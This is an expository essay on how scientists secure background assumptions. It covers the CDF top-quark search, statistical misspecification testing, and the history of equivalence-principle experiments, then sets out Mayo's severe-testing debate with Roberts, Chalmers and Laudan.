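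| Search | Candidates | Expected background | Chance of at least that many from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leptons | 2 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Low-energy lepton from a bottom quark | 7 | 3.1 | 4.1% |
| Displaced tracks from a bottom quark | 6 | 2.3 | 3.2% |

CDF put the chance of the combined result at 0.26 per cent.

The search for displaced tracks relied on the assumption that its algorithm rarely mistook other events for bottom quarks. CDF checked this against algorithms from two other subgroups, which looked for displaced tracks by different methods. In simulated top-quark events, about 75 per cent of the events that the main algorithm selected were also selected by at least one of the others. For discriminant validation, CDF used a control sample where it could measure the main algorithm's mistakes, and the others repeated only about 20 per cent of them.

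If all six candidates had been mistakes, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being repeated, the other algorithms should have picked out about one. They picked out five. On those assumptions, the chance of five or more was below 0.2 per cent. This strongly supported the assumption that the algorithm was finding bottom quarks. It was not direct evidence for the top quark, since bottom quarks have other sources too. All three algorithms also used data from the same apparatus, so their agreement was a weaker check for faults in the apparatus.

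Staley warns against giving the combined figure of 0.26 per cent the same kind of credit. That figure is correct only if the assumptions of all three searches hold, and because the searches rest on partly different assumptions, it can be wrong in more ways. The variety does protect the more modest claim that CDF had *some* evidence, because if an assumption behind one search failed, the other two could still provide weaker evidence.

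Some CDF members worried that colleagues had adjusted the selection criteria to catch more candidates. CDF helped address this worry with a separate analysis, which estimated the top quark's mass from seven of the candidates. The values clustered around 174 GeV, whereas simulated background events gave a very broad peak around 140 GeV. If most of the events were background, adjusting the criteria to raise the count would not usually produce such a cluster.

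When Staley interviewed CDF physicists in 1998, quite a few mentioned this peak. Some treated it as second-order evidence that the counts were sound. Others still distrusted the counts but treated the peak as back-up evidence, and agreed to publish because the claim to have evidence would hold even if the counts were biased. In a collaboration of several hundred people, few members can vouch for how a subgroup chose its criteria, so it helps if the conclusion doesn't depend on any one subgroup.

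### Misspecification testing

Many assumptions are statistical. A statistical model describes how the data vary by chance, and if it is wrong, the error rates that researchers calculate from it are wrong too. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) warns of tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent but an actual rate closer to 80 per cent.

*Misspecification testing* looks for evidence about whether such a model's assumptions hold before researchers rely on it. Staley (2008), in *Two Ways to Rule out Error*, treats it as one way of securing a statistical inference. Another is robust statistics, which makes an inference depend less on an assumption by using methods whose results change little when the assumption is somewhat wrong. For instance, the median of a set of numbers barely changes if one of them is far too high or low, while the mean can change a lot.

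Mayo and Spanos (2004), in *Methodology in Practice*, give an example with a deliberately absurd variable. Aris Spanos, an econometrician, took the population of the United States in each year from 1955 to 1989 and the number of pairs of shoes that his grandmother owned in the same years. He fitted a straight line:

population (in millions) = 167.1 + 1.907 × pairs of shoes + error.

The line accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in population, and its slope is almost 80 standard errors from zero. Such a result would be very unlikely to arise by chance according to the usual calculation, which assumes that the errors are independent and all come from the same normal distribution.

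A *runs test* checks part of this assumption. Mayo and Spanos took the gaps between the line and the actual population and noted whether each gap was higher or lower than the one before. A run is an unbroken series of rises or of falls. With 35 random values, the expected number of runs is (2 × 35 − 1)/3, or 23. They found 18, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The test does not rely on the straight-line model, so a fault in that model can't invalidate it, but the test cannot show which assumption has failed.

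Many researchers then make a mistake. They run a second test to see whether each error is correlated with the previous one, and if it is, they add that correlation to the model and check again. Here the repaired model passed the second check, and shoes still seemed to predict population just as well. Mayo and Spanos object that this check could not have revealed other faults, because the repaired model kept all the other assumptions of the original.

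Plotting each variable against time reveals the real problem. Both rise steadily, whereas the original model assumed that their averages stayed the same. After subtracting the trends, Mayo and Spanos found that the values also depended on those of earlier years. They built a new model that included a trend and the values from the previous two years, and tested its assumptions too. In this model the shoes added nothing. If shoes were irrelevant, an apparent effect at least as strong as the one observed would occur by chance about 82 per cent of the time. Mayo and Spanos conclude only that the new model is reliable enough for such inferences, and do not offer it as an explanation of population growth.

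One could also leave the assumptions unchecked and say so. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) defends reading a nominal error rate as the conditional claim that, *if* the assumptions held and chance were the only source of error, the test would wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most that often. Weakening a conclusion this way is legitimate, and the conditional claim is true even for the shoes, but it gives no reason to believe that shoes predict population.

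### Choosing a model after seeing the checks

Mayo and Spanos used the same data first to choose a model and then to test whether shoes mattered. The philosopher Rosenkrantz complained in 1977 that statisticians who do this are inconsistent. They condemn people who hunt through data for striking patterns, as Weber's critics suspected he had done, yet they test assumptions that nobody had named as hypotheses in advance.

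Mayo (2018), in *More Auditing*, replies that the reason to name a hypothesis in advance is to avoid biasing the answer to the primary question. Statisticians check the model to answer secondary questions, and they design these checks to be independent of the primary question.

For example, suppose ten coin tosses give five heads. If the tosses are independent and the probability of heads stays constant, the number of heads contains all the information about that probability, so the order can be used to check those assumptions. If they hold, each of the 252 possible orders of five heads and five tails is equally likely, whether or not the coin is fair. Only two of those orders put all the heads together at the start or the end, so seeing one of them would be a reason to doubt the assumptions. A researcher who throws out such sequences doesn't bias the estimate of the probability of heads,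 as long as the check is equally strict for every number of heads.

The statistician Christian Hennig accepts this reply where the independence is exact, but in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) he points out that for the vast majority of checks it isn't. He also describes what he calls the goodness-of-fit paradox, in which even a correct model will occasionally produce odd-looking data, and if researchers discard those data, what remains no longer follows the model exactly. He concludes that researchers have to investigate the effect case by case.

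One such case comes from economics. Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a group the policy affected with the change in another group. They assume that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and check whether they did so before the policy began. In simulations reported in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the check detected a drift between the groups of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63 per cent of the time with a sample of 1,000. In other simulations, the policy had no effect but the groups were drifting apart, and the samples that passed the check gave false positives more often than the nominal error rate. Those samples had passed because chance errors made the drift look smaller, and the same errors biased the estimate of the policy's effect.

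In some cases researchers can create the independence that Mayo's reply needs. Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation*, propose replacing the original estimate ĉ with

ĉ − Λγ̂,

where γ̂ is the result of the check, which should be zero apart from chance, and Λ measures how much the estimate tends to move with it. Suppose a trial assigns people at random to a job-training programme, and those in the programme happen to have earned $100 more beforehand than those outside it. If each extra dollar of earlier income goes with 50 cents of later income, the researchers subtract $50 from the estimated effect. The adjusted estimate no longer moves with the check. In large samples, its error rates are therefore the same whether or not researchers report it only after a pass. This guarantee holds if the assignment really was random. If it wasn't, the adjustment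 limits the worst possible bias but may not remove it.

Researchers still disagree about whether routine checks are worthwhile. *Against normality testing* (2023) argues that preliminary tests for normality lead people to act on departures when this is least necessary, because with a large sample the tests detect even trivial departures, which many methods then tolerate well. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) recommends judging the whole procedure, including the check and whatever method researchers switch to if the assumption fails the check. Published comparisons of this kind have given mixed results, but the combined procedure can detect real effects more often than either method alone when the assumption holds in some cases and fails in others.

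## How tests of the equivalence principle supported the metric assumption

Each check described so far supported an assumption behind a single experiment or analysis. Physicists who test theories of gravity share a much broader assumption, that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. They have supported it with more than a century of separate experiments on the equivalence principle, which Einstein used to build general relativity.

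### Metric theories and the equivalence principle

A theory that describes gravity as curved spacetime is a *metric theory*, after the metric, a mathematical rule that gives the separation between nearby points in spacetime. Will (2014), in *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment*, states three postulates for such theories:

1. Spacetime has a metric, which is symmetric in the mathematical sense.
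2. Freely falling test bodies follow geodesics, the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime. (A test body is small, and no force other than gravity acts on it.)
3. Inside a small, freely falling laboratory, the laws of physics other than gravity are those of special relativity.

General relativity meets these postulates, but so do many of its rivals. Brans–Dicke theory, one of the best known, adds a second gravitational field that helps to shape the metric, but matter responds only to the metric.

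The Einstein equivalence principle does not mention curvature at all. It owes its modern form largely to the physicist Robert Dicke, who worked on it between 1960 and 1965, and it has three parts:

- *Universality of free fall*, or the weak equivalence principle. All test bodies fall alike, whatever they are made of.
- *Local Lorentz invariance*. A local non-gravitational experiment gives the same result whatever the velocity of the freely falling laboratory.
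- *Local position invariance*. Such an experiment also gives the same result wherever and whenever in the universe one performs it.

Measuring the electric force between two charges is a non-gravitational experiment in this sense. Measuring the gravitational pull between two lead balls is not.

### Free fall

Each part of the principle has its own *violation parameter*, a number that is zero if the assumption holds exactly and that experiments can bound. For free fall it is the Eötvös ratio, named after the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös. If two bodies fall with accelerations a₁ and a₂, then

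η = 2|a₁ − a₂| / |a₁ + a₂|,

which is the difference between the accelerations divided by their average. A difference could arise because a body's mass includes several kinds of energy. If electromagnetic energy, say, contributed more to a body's weight than to its resistance to acceleration, materials containing more of it would fall faster.

Eötvös hung two objects of different materials from a fine wire. If gravity had accelerated them differently, the wire would have twisted, and the twist would have changed when he turned the apparatus. Dicke's group at Princeton and Vladimir Braginsky's in Moscow later used the pull of the sun instead of the Earth's. The Earth's rotation turned their apparatus, so a violation would have made the twist rise and fall every 24 hours.

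The most precise test took place on a French satellite that flew from 2016 to 2018. Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, compared two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, made of a platinum alloy and a titanium alloy. Electric forces held the cylinders in place as they fell around the Earth, and a violation would have appeared as a difference between the forces needed to hold them there. The satellite's orbit and spin changed the direction of the Earth's pull at a known frequency, so the team looked for the difference at that frequency.

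They also flew a second instrument with two platinum cylinders. Because these cylinders had the same composition, any signal from them would have pointed to a fault. This kind of check is called discriminant validation. The control pair passed, with a result of (0.0 ± 1.1) × 10⁻¹⁵ and an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on systematic error.

One step in the analysis could have caused trouble. The data contained brief glitches, probably from crackling in the satellite's insulation, and the team noticed that sessions with an unusually strong signal lost some of it once they removed these. Deleting data that look like a violation might also delete a real one. The team therefore used a fixed statistical rule to identify the glitches, added artificial violations to the data, and confirmed that the analysis still measured them correctly. The final result for titanium and platinum was

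η = (−1.5 ± 2.3 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁵,

where the first uncertainty is statistical and the second systematic. (The team allowed η to be negative so that it would show which material fell faster.) That is more than a million times as precise as Eötvös's result.

### Velocity and position

If the results of experiments depended on velocity, some state of motion would be special. The natural candidate is rest relative to the cosmic background radiation, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, through which the solar system moves at about 370 km/s. A simple way to describe a violation is to suppose that light travels at a slightly different speed from the top speed that matter can approach. In units where matter's top speed is 1 and light's is c, the violation parameter is

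δ = c⁻² − 1.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular arms and back to look for a difference in travel time. The expected difference is proportional to δ and to the square of the ratio of the Earth's speed to light's. That square is about 1.5 millionths, so a δ of 10⁻⁹ would change the travel time by roughly one part in 10¹⁵. Modern versions of the experiment can detect a change this small by comparing the frequencies of electromagnetic resonators that point in different directions.

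Vernon Hughes and Ronald Drever found a more sensitive method in 1959 and 1960. They looked for shifts in the energy levels of atomic nuclei as the Earth's rotation turned their apparatus. Such experiments give by far the tightest limits on δ. Damour (2025), in *Experimental Tests of Gravitational Theory*, gives a precision of 10⁻²⁹ for the best ones, but that figure describes how closely the different constituents of matter share a single metric and is not a bound on δ. The bounds on δ also depend on a background assumption, the speed of 370 km/s.

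Position invariance is testable through the gravitational redshift. A clock near the ground runs slow compared with an identical clock higher up, so light that climbs between them arrives with a lower frequency than the upper clock would produce. The size of the fractional change in frequency is

Z = (1 + α)ΔU/c²,

where ΔU is the difference in gravitational potential and c is again the ordinary speed of light. The violation parameter α is zero if position makes no difference, and otherwise may depend on the kind of clock.

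Robert Pound, Glen Rebka and Joseph Snider measured the effect with gamma rays in a tower at Harvard between 1960 and 1965, to an accuracy of 1 per cent. In 1976 Robert Vessot and Martin Levine sent a hydrogen maser, a very stable atomic clock, about 10,000 km up on a rocket. They confirmed the expected shift, about four parts in 10¹⁰, to within 0.02 per cent. Another method compares two different kinds of clock side by side while the Earth carries them through the sun's gravitational field. If the clocks had different values of α, their readings would drift apart.

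The main bounds from these experiments are as follows.

| Violation parameter | Test | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| η (free fall) | Eötvös's balance | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| | Torsion balances in the 2000s | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| | MICROSCOPE, first result, 2017 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| | MICROSCOPE, final result, 2022 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| δ (velocity) | Masers linked by 21 km of optical fibre | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | Resonators pointing in different directions | 10⁻⁹ |
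| α (position) | Gamma rays in a tower, 1960–65 | 10⁻² |
| | Maser on a rocket, 1976 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | Different clocks side by side | about 10⁻⁶, for the difference in α |

Position invariance applies to time as well as place, so the constants of non-gravitational physics should not change. About two billion years ago, a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon became a natural nuclear reactor, and the isotopes it left depend on the strength of electromagnetism at the time. According to Damour, that strength has changed by no more than about one part in 10⁸ since then.

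Some experiments seemed to find violations. In 1986 Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues reanalysed Eötvös's data and proposed a fifth force, about 1 per cent as strong as gravity and with a range of a few hundred metres. Two early experiments supported the proposal, but all the others found no such force. In 1999 John Webb's group reported evidence from the light of distant quasars that electromagnetism was slightly weaker in the past. In 2014 the group was still reporting such changes, but other groups had failed to confirm them.

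### From the principle to curved spacetime

None of these experiments measures curvature. To get from them to metric theories, Will relies on an argument with roughly these steps:

1. In small, freely falling laboratories, the non-gravitational laws do not depend on the laboratory's velocity, or on where and when it is. This is what Lorentz and position invariance require.
2. The only known laws that behave this way are those compatible with special relativity, such as Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism.
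3. So special relativity, which has a metric of its own, holds in every such laboratory.
4. In such a laboratory, test bodies of every composition move in straight lines, because they all fall together with it.
5. Paths that are straight in every small region are geodesics of a curved spacetime.

Steps 1 to 3 give the first and third postulates of a metric theory, and steps 4 and 5 give the second.

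The second step is the weakest, because Will appeals to "the only laws we know of", which leaves open laws nobody has thought of. Physicists have had a strong incentive to find such laws, so their failure is some evidence that there are none, but not proof. The argument also assumes that the equivalence principle holds exactly, while experiments only show that any violations are small.

Will has acknowledged this gap. In a conference paper from the late 1980s, *Metric and Non-Metric Theories of Gravity*, Will wrote that the evidence suggests "very strongly" that metric theories describe gravity best. In the discussion afterwards, Ronald Hellings asked whether the experiments ruled out every non-metric theory. Will replied that they did not do so rigorously, but that more accurate experiments make it harder for any given non-metric theory to fit the results.

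One theory they discussed, John Moffat's, has a metric that is not symmetric. Its supporters said it agreed with every experiment to date. Will had recently noticed that the theory's equations for electromagnetism violated the equivalence principle, and thought that an experiment comparing the fall of uranium and copper might therefore constrain it.

### Schiff's conjecture

The argument needs all three parts of the principle. Around 1960 Leonard Schiff conjectured that any complete and self-consistent theory in which test bodies fall alike must also satisfy the other two parts. The conjecture is plausible because the equations that determine how a hydrogen atom falls also determine its energy levels, and therefore the rate of a hydrogen clock. If Schiff was right, free-fall experiments alone can support the whole principle.

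An argument from the conservation of energy supports part of the conjecture. Imagine an atom at a height H above the ground.

1. The atom drops from a state A to a lower state B and emits light of frequency ν. The light carries energy hν, where h is Planck's constant.
2. The atom falls to the ground with acceleration g_B and gains kinetic energy m_B·g_B·H. The light also travels down, and arrives with frequency ν′.
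3. On the ground, the energy of the light and the fall turns the atom back into state A. The energy left over must be exactly enough to lift it to where it started, which takes m_A·g_A·H.

Otherwise one could repeat the cycle and create energy from nothing. The balance is therefore

hν′ − hν = m_A·g_A·H − m_B·g_B·H.

If both states fall with the same acceleration g, the right-hand side is (m_A − m_B)gH. The difference in mass is hν/c², so the frequency changes by the fraction gH/c², which is the standard gravitational shift. If the energy released in the transition instead weighs 1 + α times as much as it should, the two states fall with different accelerations, and the same balance gives a shift of (1 + α)gH/c². A violation of free fall therefore implies a matching violation of position invariance. The argument assumes Lorentz invariance, which allows an atom's inertial mass to be treated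 as its total energy divided by c².

Alan Lightman and David Lee published a more formal proof in 1973, for a restricted class of theories. They described gravity with four functions of the gravitational potential. Two of them, T and H (no longer a height), govern the motion of charged particles, and the other two, ε and μ, govern electric and magnetic fields. Every metric theory satisfies

ε = μ = √(H/T).

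Lightman and Lee calculated how a body made of charged particles would fall, and found that its internal structure does not affect its fall if and only if this condition holds. But their proof covers only electromagnetic forces and a static gravitational field that is the same in every direction around its source.

Within that framework, Will reports, free-fall experiments confine α for a hydrogen maser to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, a limit some seventy times tighter than the one from the rocket's direct measurement. But the shortcut can fail outside the framework. Will considers a rigorous proof of the full conjecture impossible and cites several special counterexamples, including one by the physicist Wei-Tou Ni. The separate tests of velocity and position are therefore still necessary, even though they are often less precise.

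### What the parameters measure

Once physicists assume that some metric theory is right, they can ask which one. Metric theories differ only in how matter produces the metric. When gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, as in the solar system, the metric has the same form in nearly every metric theory, and only the coefficients of its terms differ. The parametrized post-Newtonian (PPN) framework replaces these coefficients with ten parameters. In general relativity, γ and β equal 1 and the other eight equal 0.

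The parameter γ describes how much a given mass curves space. It appears in the formula for the bending of starlight:

deflection = ½(1 + γ) × 1.75/d arcseconds,

where d is the light's closest distance from the sun's centre, in solar radii. The first half of the effect is the same in every metric theory. It follows from the equivalence principle, and Einstein had calculated it by 1911, before he completed general relativity. It gives the bending relative to straight lines near the sun, of the kind one could mark out with rigid rods. But space near the sun is curved, so these lines themselves bend relative to straight lines far away. This supplies the other half, and its size depends on γ.

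The Newtonian value of 0.87 arcseconds that Dyson and Eddington considered in 1919 thus corresponds to γ = 0, and Einstein's 1.75 to γ = 1. Their best result, 1.98 arcseconds, corresponds to a γ of about 1.26, with a probable error of 0.14. The best measurement today comes from radio signals that passed near the sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft. Damour gives it as

γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵.

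Lightman and Lee's functions show why interpreting the bending of light requires the metric assumption. The functions ε and μ determine how the speed of light varies near the sun, and therefore how much light bends, while T and H determine how planets move. An experimenter can learn about the space that planets move through by watching light bend only if the metric condition links these functions. Without that link, the experimenter could measure the deflection just as accurately but could not interpret the result as a value of γ.

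Mayo, who writes λ where Will writes γ, arranges these tests in the levels described earlier:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model | Test what metric theories predict for the PPN parameters, and set limits on them | How much does mass curve space? |
| Experimental model | Take general relativity's value as the null hypothesis, and use the result to set upper and lower bounds | Hypotheses about λ in optical and radio deflection experiments |
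| Data model | Estimate several parameters at once by least squares, using models of sources such as eclipses, quasars or spacecraft | An estimate of λ from the raw data |
| Data generation and design | Decide how to collect and model the data | |

The metric assumption is part of the primary model, which is used to compare only metric theories. Checks at the lower levels, such as whether the telescope kept its scale, cannot test this assumption. Mayo explains that physicists supported it with a separate series of tests, whose null hypotheses were that bodies of different composition fall in the same way. The equivalence principle was the primary question in those experiments, which had their own experimental and data models.

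Some measurements belong to both lines of work. Kenneth Nordtvedt showed in the 1960s that in many metric theories, a massive body's own gravitational energy changes how fast it falls. The Earth has more of this energy for its mass than the Moon does, so in these theories the two would fall towards the sun at different rates. This would shift the Moon's orbit by about 13 metres times a combination of PPN parameters that is zero in general relativity. Observatories have bounced lasers off reflectors on the Moon since 1969 and have not found this shift.

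But the Earth and the Moon also differ in composition, with different proportions of iron and silicates. If composition affected free fall, it could cancel the effect that Nordtvedt predicted. A group at the University of Washington therefore compared test bodies that resembled the Earth and the Moon in composition, and found that their accelerations matched to within 1.4 parts in 10¹³. The uncertainty of the lunar measurements has since fallen to 2.4 parts in 10¹⁴, so the Washington result is no longer precise enough to rule out a cancellation at that level. MICROSCOPE was more precise than either, but it compared titanium and platinum rather than materials resembling the Earth and the Moon.

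### The redshift's change of role

Einstein proposed the gravitational redshift as a crucial test of general relativity. Astronomers looked for it in sunlight for almost fifty years, but the results were inconclusive or contradictory because gas moving in the sun's outer layers also shifts the light. Some people took the failure as a reason to doubt the theory. Astronomers first measured the solar effect reliably in 1962.

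Physicists now think that these experiments test only the equivalence principle. The argument uses two identical clocks, one at the bottom of a tower and one at the top, and two freely falling laboratories. The first laboratory is momentarily at rest beside the lower clock when that clock emits a signal. The second is momentarily at rest beside the upper clock when the signal arrives. If position invariance holds, each clock ticks at its normal rate in the laboratory beside it. But the first laboratory has been falling while the signal travelled, so the two laboratories are now moving relative to each other. The redshift is the ordinary Doppler shift between them. This reasoning does not depend on how matter produces the metric, so every metric theory predicts the same shift.

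Mayo describes this as a discovery about what the experiment tests. General relativity and Brans–Dicke theory differ on other matters but predict the same redshift, so measuring it cannot favor one over the other. The measurements remained valuable, but as evidence for the assumption that both theories share. However, Will notes that an experiment precise enough to detect much smaller effects, which depend on the square of the gravitational potential, would distinguish between metric theories.

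### How far the support reaches

The experiments support the metric assumption only to the precision they have reached, and there are reasons to expect the assumption to fail at higher precision. String theory, for example, predicts additional fields that affect some kinds of matter more than others. These would make bodies made of different materials fall differently, but physicists cannot yet calculate the strength or range of the effect.

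Will therefore concludes only that the viable theories are metric, or possibly metric apart from very weak or short-range effects. This is Staley's strategy of weakening a claim until the evidence can support it. The weaker claim is enough for the PPN tests as long as any non-metric effects are too small to matter at the tests' precision. Physicists could also describe a new field as an extra kind of matter and keep the equivalence principle for gravity itself. Will regards this choice as partly a matter of terminology.

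Damour notes that in some theories of this kind, a new field violates the equivalence principle, and the limits on that violation can constrain the PPN parameter γ more tightly than Cassini's measurement did.

The PPN framework has limits that better tests of free fall would not remove. It applies only to weak gravity, where GM/Rc² is small (G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is a mass and R a distance). This quantity is below 10⁻⁵ throughout the solar system but about 0.2 for a neutron star. Damour describes metric theories that can match general relativity as closely as one likes in the solar system, yet differ from it drastically for neutron stars. So even if the metric assumption is correct, the solar-system results may mislead anyone who applies them to stronger gravity. The ten parameters also leave out some metric theories, such as those with certain short-range fields. In the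 conference paper, Will warned that the framework should not "shackle experimentalists" to one way of looking for new effects.

### Which came first

The modern PPN framework dates from the 1960s, when Nordtvedt developed an early form that Will later extended. In 1969, radio astronomers began measuring the deflection of waves from quasars, and laser measurements of the Moon began. By then physicists already had the free-fall experiments of Eötvös and Dicke, the nuclear experiments of Hughes and Drever, and the Harvard redshift measurement. The modern tests therefore began with support for all three parts of the equivalence principle.

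But that support was uneven. The redshift was known only to 1 per cent, and Lightman and Lee had not yet published their proof. Physicists went on testing the assumption while they relied on it. The rocket flight took place in 1976, the year the Viking landers on Mars began to provide one of the best measurements of γ, and MICROSCOPE's first result came fourteen years after Cassini's.

The earliest version of the framework, which Damour credits essentially to Eddington, does not fit this order. It used only β and γ. Eddington died in 1944, when the redshift of sunlight was still in dispute, so he was comparing metric theories long before anyone had good evidence for position invariance. The metric assumption therefore had partial support before the modern tests, but hardly any when the first parameters were introduced.

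### Five conditions

Neither Will nor Mayo lists the conditions that made it possible to secure the metric assumption. The following five are an interpretation of this history, not an established result:

1. *The tests did not presuppose the later framework.* Eötvös needed no value of γ to see whether his wire twisted. Lightman and Lee's functions also cover many non-metric theories, so physicists could describe a failure of the assumption without first assuming it.
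2. *A violation parameter had a measurable bound.* Physicists could say how badly the assumption might fail, and compare that with the precision of a later test, as they did for the Earth and the Moon.
3. *An argument led from the tests to the general claim.* Without one, MICROSCOPE would tell us about titanium and platinum but not about spacetime. Gravitational physics meets this condition less fully than the others, because the argument relies on known laws.
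4. *Rival theories agreed on the assumption.* Supporters of general relativity and of Brans–Dicke theory could use the same framework without favouring either side.
5. *The assumption had a stated domain.* Physicists knew to what precision they had tested it, and they used the parameters for weak gravity and slow motion.

A single historical case cannot show that all five conditions are necessary. Thomson secured an assumption about the gas in his tube without arguing about gases in general, because he needed it only for that tube. The third and fourth conditions matter more when many researchers who study different systems and favour different theories rely on the same assumption.

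## Whether assumptions must be secured before they are used

Philosophers disagree about whether investigators must secure an assumption before they use it. Physicists kept testing the metric assumption while they relied on it, and Eddington relied on it before anyone had good evidence for position invariance.

The argument for securing assumptions first runs roughly as follows:

1. How severe a test is depends on its background assumptions.
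2. If one of them is false, a false claim can pass, as it did in Hertz's experiment.
3. The result itself won't reveal this, because it looks the same either way.
4. So each assumption needs support that does not come from the claim under test.

This rules out circular support. Hertz could not have argued that the electric force reached the rays because the shadow behaved as expected for neutral rays. But it does not follow that the support has to come before the experiment. Thomson measured the gas fourteen years after Hertz's experiment, and his measurements would have been no more informative if someone had made them beforehand.

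The conclusion that assumptions must be supported before they are used needs a further premise, such as that people will act on the result before anyone finds the error, and that this will do more harm than waiting. That premise is true of a drug trial if doctors start prescribing the drug the next month, but it is much less plausible for the cathode ray experiments of 1883.

### The regress

Taken literally, the demand for earlier support also seems impossible to meet. A check relies on assumptions of its own, so if every assumption had to be checked beforehand, nobody could make the first check. Thomson's check on the gas relied on his instruments, and a check on those would have relied on something else.

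In *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, Roberts uses the 1919 eclipse to ask whether the assumptions behind a test need only be true or must also have passed severe tests. Truth alone seems too little, because a lucky guess could then turn a result into good evidence. But testing every assumption severely would be very demanding. Even the claim that starlight bent by 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge on that one day depends on the assumption that nothing else bent the light on its way to one set of plates but not the other. A dust cloud with strange optical properties could have done so. To test the assumption severely, astronomers would have to rule out every such cause, known or unknown, along the whole path of the light.

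One of Mayo's replies is that a check can usually be cruder than the test it supports, as Lindemann's check was when he ruled out the sun's corona as a lens.

In *Learning from Error*, Mayo adds that investigators who know enough about an error can subtract it, as radio astronomers learned to do in the 1970s with the corona's effect on waves from quasars. She also argues that a conclusion can be more reliable than the inferences that lead to it. Each year's estimate of the waves' deflection was scarcely better than those of 1919, but several years' estimates together gave a highly accurate value. Her argument holds for errors that vary from year to year, but averaging doesn't correct a false assumption that every year's estimate shares.

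If investigators can neither test an assumption nor correct for it, Mayo requires them to report it, along with the claims it prevents from passing a severe test. She thinks such reports help science progress, because others can use them to decide what to test next.

These replies stop the regress in practice, though not in logic. Investigators stop checking when any remaining error would be too small to matter or when nobody has a specific reason to suspect one. The replies also make Mayo's position more permissive than it first appears, since investigators may use an assumption they have not secured as long as they don't claim more than it supports.

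### Severe tests of broad theories

The equivalence principle is a much harder case than the gas in a tube, because it covers all matter at every place and time. Several philosophers argue that no claim so broad can pass a severe test.

John Earman wrote in 1993 that physicists in 1919 had explored only a small part of the possible gravitational theories, so they could not be confident that no rival to general relativity made the same prediction for the bending of light. Mayo agrees, and says her account should imply that general relativity as a whole had not passed a severe test in 1919. Only narrower claims had, such as those about the size of the deflection.

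Larry Laudan replied that this changes the subject. According to Roberts, he called it "balkanization" because Mayo explained how evidence supports many small pieces of a theory, when people wanted to know how it supports the theory as a whole. Mayo responds that it is valuable to know which particular errors a theory is free of. She also thinks a narrow result can occasionally settle a broad question. For example, if general relativity predicts a kind of gravitational radiation that no other theory does, detecting that radiation would rule out all its rivals at once, within the range of conditions it covers.

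Alan Chalmers goes further and says that even simple experimental laws cannot meet Mayo's standard. Any general claim goes beyond the data, so it might hold in the cases observed and fail elsewhere, or some other theory with the same predictions might be true. He concludes that the standard is too strict. In his view, scientists accept a theory when it fits so many unrelated phenomena that the fit would be a remarkable coincidence if the theory were false.

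In *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, Mayo answers that Chalmers relies on *rigged alternatives*, which are rivals to a hypothesis defined so that they agree with any evidence in its favour. Someone who always lets such rivals count against a hypothesis would never accept a true one, however good the evidence, so this way of arguing is unreliable. It would also defeat Chalmers's own argument from coincidence, since one could invent a rigged rival there too.

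Mayo also rejects his claim that scientists have to accept a theory in order to explore new areas with it. They can assume it just to see what follows. In the late 1970s, physicists used Nathan Rosen's theory of gravity, without having to believe it, to derive a prediction about a pulsar that orbits another star. The theory implied that the orbit should slow down, but observations showed it speeding up.

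But some rivals are not rigged, and Roberts describes a way to make one for any broad theory. The method is to add a new field that changes how bodies move wherever it is strong, but that happens to be weak everywhere anyone has done an experiment. The new theory agrees with every result so far but predicts different ones elsewhere. For example, bodies might all fall alike near the Earth because such a field faded as the universe expanded. General relativity was a real rival of this sort to Newton's theory. It would have produced the same results, to within the precision of the time, in every test that Newton's theory passed, so by Mayo's definition none of those tests was a severe test of Newton's whole theory.

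Roberts is right about unrestricted claims. Mayo's complaint about rigged alternatives does not answer him, because physicists take some fields of this kind seriously, including those that string theory predicts. His objection matters less for restricted claims. Roberts accepts that the free-fall experiments severely test whether the materials they used fall alike, to within a very small difference, in the region where the experiments took place. A measurement of γ in the solar system needs little more than that.

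Mayo reaches much the same conclusion. She allows investigators to use a theory if it has passed severe tests, or if their conclusions would hold even if it were false. She says they often use only a limit on how far the theory can be from the truth, rather than the theory itself. A broad assumption can therefore be secure in a restricted form, but relying on it beyond that restriction is risky.

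Roberts would rather call a test severe *relative to* a stated set of assumptions, which need not have passed severe tests themselves. Almost anything could then pass, given convenient assumptions, so he would count only assumptions that let investigators measure something they otherwise couldn't, in several ways that might disagree. The metric assumption qualifies because it has let physicists measure γ by several methods, and the results have agreed. Nobody can calculate how likely that agreement would be if the assumption were false, so Roberts does not call this a severe test. But the assumption could have failed it, and the test became possible only once people used the assumption.

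### Newtonian gravity

Smith argues in *Closing the Loop* that astronomers tested Newton's law of gravity in this way for more than two centuries. They assumed the law was true and calculated how the planets and the moon would move if only the known forces acted on them. The calculations almost never matched the observations exactly, but astronomers usually kept the law and concluded that they had left something out.

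Smith argues that the law could still fail, because a missing cause had to have other effects that astronomers could look for. Newton seems to have accepted this requirement. His theory gave only half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit turns, and he apparently wondered whether the Earth's magnetism supplied the rest. But he did not use the gap to calculate the strength of the magnetic force, which he went on treating as unknown. In 1749 Alexis-Claude Clairaut found that a fuller calculation closed the gap without any magnetism.

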